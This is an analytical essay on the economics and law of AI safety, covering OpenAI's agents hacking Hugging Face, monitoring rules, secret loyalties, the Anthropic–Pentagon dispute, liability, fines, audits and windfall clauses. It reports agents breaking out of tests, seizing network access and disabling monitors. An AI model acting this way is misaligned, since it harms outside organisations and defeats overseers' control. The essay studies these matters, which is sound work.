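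OpenAI staff missed chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and prohibited internet access. The staff who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. METR and Redwood Research investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For the weeks before that, outsiders rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

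#### What it cost OpenAI

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data. A firm that reacted only to direct damage to its business might have changed little in response.

OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work. It describes the setback to its research as significant but gives no figure. The threat of lawsuits (California sued in November) and of lost trust probably influenced these decisions. The agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network, which any owner would want to prevent. The incident is therefore good evidence that a firm will sacrifice research progress for control after a public failure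 that also threatens the firm, but much weaker evidence about how it would respond to failures that harm only outsiders.

OpenAI already had protections that might have prevented the attack. When it later ran the same kind of test on a model with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers, the model's tendency to break into computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. These are the company's own estimates, and it had improved its monitors with hindsight, so the monitors may work less well against new kinds of misbehaviour.

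OpenAI had not applied these protections to the July tests because it wanted to measure what the models could do and had concentrated its monitoring on work it considered riskier. It protected its customers better than it protected outsiders from its internal tests, as one would expect from a company seeking profit. But OpenAI does not say that it left the monitors off to save money, and a careful charity might have made the same mistake.

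OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as running the models being monitored. At that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion on running agents in tests would spend another $200 million on monitoring them. That is a lot to spend on preventing something that may never happen, and a rival that skipped monitoring could run a fifth more tests for the same money.

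#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning. For models like Astra, it requires monitoring during any tool use. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't show that a top-priority alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, which helps explain why OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

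In training, models now also earn rewards for reporting that a task is broken or stopping when they can't finish it safely, and OpenAI is teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents. These changes address the causes of the July attack, so they should be more useful than punishing the model afterward.

But the monitors can fail too. OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

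Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also saw models escape from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, but the models can't be compared fairly without knowing how long the institute tested each one.

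### Models that help build their successors

Unlike the insurer, an AI developer depends on its models to help build new ones. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so switching Claude off for a month would delay the next model. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News.

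Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and its developer checks for flaws each time it builds a new generation. If independent researchers miss the flaw 10 per cent of the time, the chance that it survives three checks is one in a thousand. If the developer leaves the checks to the flawed model, which misses the flaw half the time, the chance is one in eight. It could be far higher, because a model that misses its own flaw once may miss it every time for the same reason.

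A developer can reduce this danger by using a different company's model for some of the checks, or by keeping enough people who understand the work. Both cost money and take time. Anthropic also warns that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus plays down the danger by treating alignment mostly as a routine problem.

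Anthropic gave another sign that it takes the risk seriously in August, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) also reports that the company had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Customers and rivals therefore could not test it. A developer that does its most important work with such a model depends on a system that few outsiders have examined.

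OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. That may be the only way to match the speed of an attack. The people in charge will then also need one set of AI systems to check whether another is following instructions.

### If every order is obeyed

Workers' refusals can restrain a political leader as well as a company. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this restraint. A president, a general or the head of an AI company would need almost nobody's cooperation if AI systems that obeyed only him replaced soldiers and officials.

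They also worry about secret loyalties. Someone who helps train a model could make it serve him while it appears to serve everyone, and the model could then pass this loyalty on to its successors. This might harm an owner as much as the public.

Whether replacing people makes an illegal order more likely to succeed depends on how developers train the systems. Suppose the order succeeds only if ten commanders all obey it, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the order succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. Ten copies of a completely obedient system would carry it out every time. But if training gave the system a 95 per cent chance of refusing, and every copy made the same choice, the order would succeed only 5 per cent of the time. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders to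 check the systems for hidden loyalties.

One objection is that human refusal has never been very dependable. Many coups have succeeded because soldiers obeyed, and an officer who expects his colleagues to obey is more likely to obey too. The chance that all ten commanders obey could therefore be much higher than 11 per cent. This weakens the case for keeping people in every post and adds to the case for training AI systems to refuse more dependably than people do.

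A would-be dictator would also face opponents with AI systems of their own. Courts, rival parties, state governments and other companies could use them to detect or resist a plot. That protection works only while no group has much stronger systems than everyone else. A would-be dictator would also still need people for some time, since software can't occupy a television station or guard a prisoner.

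A harder objection is that AI systems that refuse orders could themselves be dangerous. Researchers want to be able to correct or shut down a model that goes wrong, and a model that judges its owner's orders might decide to resist. But a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without turning his gun on his officers, and a developer could similarly train a model to decline harmful work but still accept being switched off. It is uncertain whether training can reliably produce both behaviors in a very capable model.

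Owners also have to decide who writes the list of orders a model should refuse. A customer may see a safeguard against abuse as a fault in a product it paid for.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down, and in March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label lets the department bar its contractors from using Claude in their defense work.

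The department still describes the limits as wider than Anthropic does. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He asked who supplies the department if not weapons developers.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

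| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Does the law require a bad motive on Anthropic's part? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly stating its views on AI. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with Anthropic's control over the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivering it. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, any customer that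 can't train its own model depends on a company that might change the model.

The court also treated a possible refusal as a danger. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and the department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court asked only whether this fear was reasonable and did not have to find that Claude was unreliable. Freedom Bunker, again citing CNBC, reports that the department used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had failed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that using Claude was an urgent danger, although an army needs time to replace its software.

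Both sides have a serious argument. An elected government answers to voters for how it fights, and no voter chose Anthropic's executives to decide which operations may go ahead. But a model that will do anything its government calls lawful won't provide the refusals that Davidson and his co-authors want to preserve. Congress could settle the question by writing limits into law, so neither the company nor the department would have the final word.

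The ruling makes refusals riskier for developers. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to this label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A rival that accepts every lawful use can avoid the risk and win the contract, so selling to governments may reward developers for building the most obedient systems.

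The September ruling was still in force in late November, and contractors that used Claude in their work for the department risked breaking their contracts. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

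## Laws and contracts that change what pays

The Pentagon's label made safeguards expensive for Anthropic. Most proposals for regulating AI would do the reverse and make carelessness expensive. A developer's gain from releasing a model early is:

extra profit + first-mover advantage − its own share of the expected harm − expected penalties

Suppose that releasing a month early earns a developer an extra $300 million in profit, plus $200 million from beating its rivals. Skipping that month of tests adds $2 billion to the expected harm. The developer bears a tenth of that harm and expects no penalty, so it gains 300 + 200 − 200 − 0 = $300 million and releases early. If it had to bear a quarter of the harm, the gain would fall to zero.

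| Remedy | What it changes | What someone must observe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and compulsory insurance | The firm's share of the harm | The harm and its cause | Victims can't prove the cause, the firm goes bankrupt or insurers refuse to sell |
| Tax on expected harm | The firm's share of the harm, paid in advance | The danger, and what the developer believes about it | Developers hide their beliefs |
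| Fines, with audits and disclosure | Expected penalties | Whether the firm did its safety work | Fines are small or auditors lenient |
| Common rule on speed or compute | First-mover advantage | Every firm's training and releases | Firms train in secret or foreign rivals ignore the rule |
| Windfall clause | The largest profits | The winner's profits | The winner refuses to pay |

### Proving who caused the harm

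A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, she only has to prove that the developer caused the harm. If a criminal writes a computer virus with help from two companies' models and a free manual, each company can argue that he would have succeeded without its model.

Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm.

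Even a victim with perfect proof can't collect more than the firm is worth. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would charge firms in advance for possible disasters by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents of the same kind.

Suppose a careless practice has a 10 per cent chance of causing a small accident and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster. The disaster adds $2 billion to the expected harm, but a firm worth $1 trillion would expect to bear only $0.1 billion of that. Punitive damages of $19 billion after a small accident would add the missing $1.9 billion to the firm's expected costs, and the firm could afford to pay them. US courts are unlikely to award so much, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should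 rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. If the small accident cost $10 million, punitive damages would probably stay below $100 million.

### Insurance that nobody wants to sell

A government could make every developer buy insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect a developer's safety work and charge careless developers more. US law already requires each nuclear reactor site to carry about $500 million of insurance. Reactor owners together pay for larger losses, but the law caps total liability at roughly $16 billion, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses beyond that.

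Major insurers, however, have been trying to exclude AI from companies' liability policies, according to the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In November 2025, the Financial Times named AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among the insurers that had asked US regulators for permission to do so.

AI accidents are hard to insure partly because many customers could claim at once. An insurer can cover 10,000 factories against fire because few of them burn in the same year. But if 10,000 firms use the same model and a fault costs each of them $1 million, the insurer owes $10 billion in one week. Insurers also lack a long record of AI accidents to base prices on. A law that made insurance compulsory might therefore have to create a shared fund like the one for nuclear reactors. Otherwise, developers might be unable to buy the required policy.

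### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. No court had ruled on either claim when the article appeared.

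Proving the cause should be easier here than in most AI cases, because OpenAI has already traced the attack to its own agents. The dispute is more likely to be about how careful OpenAI was. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Boone reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found.

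In a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta also refers to 80 known incidents. These are cases in which OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents during tests, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on $1,250 for each of about 240,000 communications.

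Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Those profits may be small, because an internal test earns nothing directly. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than the penalties, since it might delay every later model.

Bonta can also enforce the binding security commitments in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with his office, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

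At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit, which its attorney general calls the first by a state, includes claims of gross negligence and strict liability, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. California's case is the more useful test for externalities because it concerns people and organisations that were not OpenAI's customers.

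### Why a tax on expected harm is hard to set

A tax could make a developer pay before anyone is hurt, so nobody would have to prove in court what caused the harm. A Pigouvian tax equals the cost of the harm a firm does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues study how such a tax would work for a developer that can sell a model to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of users first.

If the tax is collected after the harm happens, it works only when the developer and the regulator agree about the danger. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits, all of which the developer can collect through its price. The regulator expects the model to do $15 billion of harm, but the developer expects $5 billion. The developer therefore expects to gain $5 billion after tax and releases the model, even though the regulator expects society to lose $5 billion overall.

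The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of $15 billion in advance, which would stop this release. But even with this tax, an optimistic developer would expose too many people to the model during testing. A trial on a few users can show whether a model is safe enough to sell to everyone, and the developer values the trial more than the regulator does because it expects good news.

In the model, the best number of users for a trial is proportional to V^(1/(1 − α)), up to a limit beyond which extra users add no information. V is the expected value of what the trial could reveal, and α, which is below 1, measures how much the chance of learning something depends on the number of users. If α is 0.5 and the developer's V is twice the regulator's, the developer will want four times as many users as the regulator.

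A higher tax on optimistic developers would correct this, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic each one is. A developer would pay less tax by pretending to be worried, and nobody can check what it really believes.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour an approval system. The regulator decides whether an AI model needs a trial and how many people may take part, then uses the results to decide whether the developer can release it. This gives the best outcome, judged by the regulator's own estimate of the danger, without anyone having to know what the developer thinks. The proof can't show that a regulator with poor judgement would do well. The abstract of an earlier version reached a different conclusion: neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself, but testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The case for approval seems to depend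 on details of the theoretical model.

In practice, approval before release can also come too late, as it would have for the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests.

The United States took a small step towards reviews in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It gives the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before a developer shares them with other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Early access does not by itself let the government refuse a release. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models, so that Congress and the public could see how the government uses its access.

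### What the laws require

Several laws make developers report on their safety work and fine them if they don't. The table shows the main rules for large developers in December 2026, alongside the voluntary White House Accord.

| Rule | Main duties | Status | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents, protect them from theft | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
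| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | None |

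None of these rules sets a minimum time for testing. Under California's law, a developer can test a model for just one day if its own framework allows this and it describes the test honestly. The law punishes developers that break their promises, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less.

#### Fines and three weeks of sales

Anthropic's revenue between July and September 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate it takes in $1 million every eight minutes. If releasing a model three weeks early raised revenue by a tenth during those weeks, the early release would bring in about $390 million more before costs (21 × $185 million × 0.1).

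A $1 million fine in California would offset about a quarter of 1 per cent of that sum, and a $3 million fine in New York would offset less than 1 per cent. Even if a rushed release broke California's law in ten separate ways, the fines would offset less than 3 per cent.

The European fine is much larger, but the EU calculates it from the previous year's revenue. For a fine in 2026 the maximum would be 3 per cent of $4.6 billion, or $138 million, about a third of the gain from the three weeks. The maximum in 2027 will depend on revenue in 2026, which had already passed $33 billion by September, so it will be at least $1 billion, more than twice that gain. A firm that is growing quickly therefore faces a weak fine during the period when it has the most to gain from speed, and the fine becomes serious a year later.

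A fine also deters a firm only if the firm expects to be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in four, a $1 billion fine costs the firm $250 million on average, less than the $390 million it could gain. The European Commission's power to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market is stronger, since using it could cost a developer months of sales to some of its richest customers.

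### Who checks the checkers

Audits can raise the chance that someone notices neglect. Even without fines, a bad result gives customers a reason to leave and victims evidence for a lawsuit, if anyone outside the firm sees it.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

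The Accord became more definite at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

However, each company hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet to set the standards. Gan adds that the companies don't have to publish the results.

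An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. Factories there had hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported that a factory met the limits when it didn't. In the experiment, researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, but a central fund would be a cheap improvement to the Accord.

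Congress could require audits. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, has a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. In March the White House proposed a separate framework that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it. A similar federal law could replace California's and New York's rules and Illinois's measure, SB 315. Developers would then not have to follow several sets of rules, but whether they became safer would depend on what replaced the state laws.

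### One limit for every firm

Because the Accord doesn't limit speed, Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before. A common rule would have a much larger effect in Gan's model, but the ideal version would slow development for years. A milder rule that could delay the most advanced AI by no more than 12 months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. A rule that let each firm use 10 per cent of its compute to develop stronger models, instead of 50, would reduce the chance to 52 per cent.

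An inspector would have to check for cheating. Very large training runs are hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. California's law covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their top speed, would take about 29 days to reach that threshold.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers, so the chips do the same work as when they serve customers. Inspectors who saw only electricity use could mistake one for the other. They would need access to the software or to records that the company couldn't alter, and the company would worry about its trade secrets.

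A fixed limit on compute also allows more capable models over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations could match an earlier run that used eight times as many.

Foreign developers are the other difficulty. If American firms are four months ahead of a Chinese rival and a US rule makes them wait three months, their lead shrinks to one month. The EU can apply its law to any company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. But a government can't use access to its market to control a model that a foreign company or army keeps for its own use. Limits on the sale of advanced chips could slow a foreign rival for a while, though they would also encourage it to make its own.

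Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026), relying on the trade publication MediaPost, reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November and asked the court to suspend AI development. An order against all four would work like a common rule without the antitrust problem of an agreement between competitors, but it would not bind Meta or any Chinese company.

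### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause reduces the reward for being first, while a shared rule removes it. Under the clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers would promise, long before anyone knew who would win, to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the race that Armstrong and his co-authors modelled. In that race, a leader 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival can choose a safety level of only 0.3, which gives a 30 per cent chance of success.

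Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let w measure how firms feel about the donation, from 0 if they value it as much as winning the money themselves to 1 if they think it is no better than a disaster. For fully hostile firms, the leader's safety is then

lead × (1 − τw) / (1 − τ),

up to a maximum of 1. The table applies this to a prize worth 100, with w at 0.5. The winner's and loser's figures include the value they place on the donation.

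| Share of the prize promised | Chance of safe success | Winner can expect | Loser can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30 | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | 34 | 11 |
| 80% | 90% | 54 | 36 |

The winner does better by promising 80 per cent of the prize than by keeping it all, because the promise makes it three times as likely to have a prize. The loser now gets something, so it has less reason to gamble on an unsafe model. The effect depends on how much firms value the donations. If they regarded the money as wasted, w would be 1 and the promise would change nothing.

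Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from signing the clause when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that it take effect only after every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up part of its prize while a rival keeps everything. They also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead.

Making the winner pay is harder. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The firm could also avoid showing a profit. A developer that spends all its revenue on compute for its next model, as Anthropic nearly does, might become extremely powerful without ever owing a donation. Company stock handed over in advance would be harder to take back than a promise to donate future profits.

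Investors may push a company to abandon a windfall clause. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns worked rather like one, and OpenAI removed it in 2025, long before it would have applied, because investors wanted it gone. The model by Bova and colleagues has no investors, so it leaves out this motive for breaking the promise.

A windfall clause also has little effect on decisions about next month's release. O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind annual profits of about 1 per cent of the world's output, which would now be more than $1 trillion. Much less money is at stake when a developer decides whether to test for three more weeks.

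### What the companies lobby for

Developers have opposed some rules and supported others. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them for harm. After the legislature softened the bill, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic supported the milder SB 53 a year later. In Europe, Meta refused in 2025 to sign the code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it.

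The companies and their investors also fund election campaigns. The political group Leading the Future raised more than $100 million in 2025, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who favour strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Such spending can be a good investment. If a rule would cost a developer $390 million per model release, a $100 million campaign that raised the chance of defeating it by 26 percentage points would, on average, pay for itself after one release.

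In May the White House planned to ask for up to 90 days of access to new models, but the June executive order set the figure at 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. Defense One covered the signing under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This is fairly strong evidence that lobbying weakened the order, although the White House may also have decided for itself that 90 days was too long.

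Governments have their own financial reasons to be lenient with AI companies, though California sued OpenAI despite them. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### The case that regulation costs too much

Sacks has written that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as CGTN (2026) reports. A rule that delays a useful model also delays the medical advice, cheaper software and research people would get from it, and nobody can see exactly what they lost.

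Since 1962, US law has required companies to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the missing drugs would have been of little use.

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, believe instead that society becomes safer when many people can use AI and help prepare for its dangers. They compare this to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. But their example includes laws, and an AI failure, unlike a car crash, could spread to every copy of the same model.

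A review is worth having if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a 30-day review delays a model, and its customers and developer permanently lose $3 billion of benefits. The review would be justified if it had at least a 1 per cent chance of preventing $300 billion of harm, or about a 1 in 6,700 chance of preventing a $20 trillion disaster. The chance could be lower if customers lost very little by waiting, or if the review covered only a few of the most powerful models. A careless review that finds nothing would waste the $3 billion.

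Experts think large harms are likely enough to justify considerable expense. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over five years. Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, that number fell to five. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and the experts did not estimate what the precautions would cost.
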